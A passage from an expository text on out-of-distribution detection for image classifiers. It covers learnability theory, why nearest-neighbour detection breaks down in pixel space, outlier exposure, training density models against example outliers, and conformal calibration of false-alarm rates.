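In the first positive case, every OOD input is more than τ from every possible in-distribution input. Nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1 can then accept any input within τ of a training point and flag everything else. It never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

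In pixel space, they may become rarer far too slowly, because covering a ball of radius 2τ in 3,072 dimensions takes at least 2^3072, or about 10^925, balls of radius τ. The required gap may not exist either. For the standard Gaussian with 50,000 training points, τ would have to be about 75 to accept a typical new sample, and the detector would then also accept the grey image. The method is more realistic for network features that group each class tightly, but the gap has to exist in those features.

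Fang and colleagues also give positive results. For fully connected networks and disjoint distributions, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a small colour image has 256^3072, or about 10^7398, possible versions. Without further assumptions, any image not yet seen could be OOD, so the result is of little use for predicting how well a detector can do with a realistic training set.

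A more useful condition applies when there are finitely many possible in-distributions, such as a fixed list of datasets, and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each in-distribution, a single classifier in the family comes close to the lowest error on both the in-distribution data and every out-distribution paired with it. When this condition holds, the error can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

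Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Overlap can still prevent learning, because two out-distributions that overlap different parts of the in-distribution can require different rankings. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic and suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties such as a gap. This is plausible for far-OOD images, but the experiments with cats and dogs showed that the gap can vanish for near-OOD images in the features a classifier learns.

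### Assumptions about the outliers, and training on examples

Every detector in the earlier sections relies on some such assumption. A likelihood ratio makes it explicit through its background model. If the background matches the real out-distribution and both densities are correct, no test has more power than the likelihood ratio at the same false-alarm rate, but this guarantee does not extend to other outliers.

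Training on example outliers is another way to specify what to look for. In outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and co-workers introduced in 2019, a classifier learns its usual task while an extra loss term pushes it to assign equal probabilities to all classes on a set of OOD images. A low top probability then becomes a more reliable sign that an input is OOD, at least for images like the examples.

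Zhang and colleagues tried a similar approach on a density model. A PixelCNN++ trained normally on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.097 on MNIST, because it gave the digits a higher likelihood than clothing. They then trained the model to also lower the likelihood of MNIST digits, and the AUROC rose to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So the network could separate the two datasets with little loss in performance on its main task, but the test outliers were the same kind as those used in training.

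When the real outliers differ from the examples, much of the benefit can vanish, as it did for the classifier that Shafaei and colleagues trained on one OOD set and tested on others. Training on examples can even do harm. In the one-dimensional example of Li and colleagues, the OOD data had a higher mean than the in-distribution data, so treating larger values as more suspicious worked better than measuring distance from the in-distribution mean. If a detector learns this rule and the real outliers lie equally far below the mean, its AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.079 because it treats the lowest values as the safest, while the distance does as well as before.

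A broad collection of examples should reduce this risk, since it is harder to separate from the training data by a single feature. Choosing the collection still involves guessing which inputs the detector will receive, and a large collection from the web may include in-distribution images, which would train the detector to flag them.

Conformal calibration still controls the false-alarm rate of a detector trained this way, as long as the calibration images were not used in training. Badly chosen examples therefore reduce the detector's power without causing extra false alarms. The developer cannot measure the loss of power on in-distribution data and may discover it only after the detector has missed real OOD inputs.
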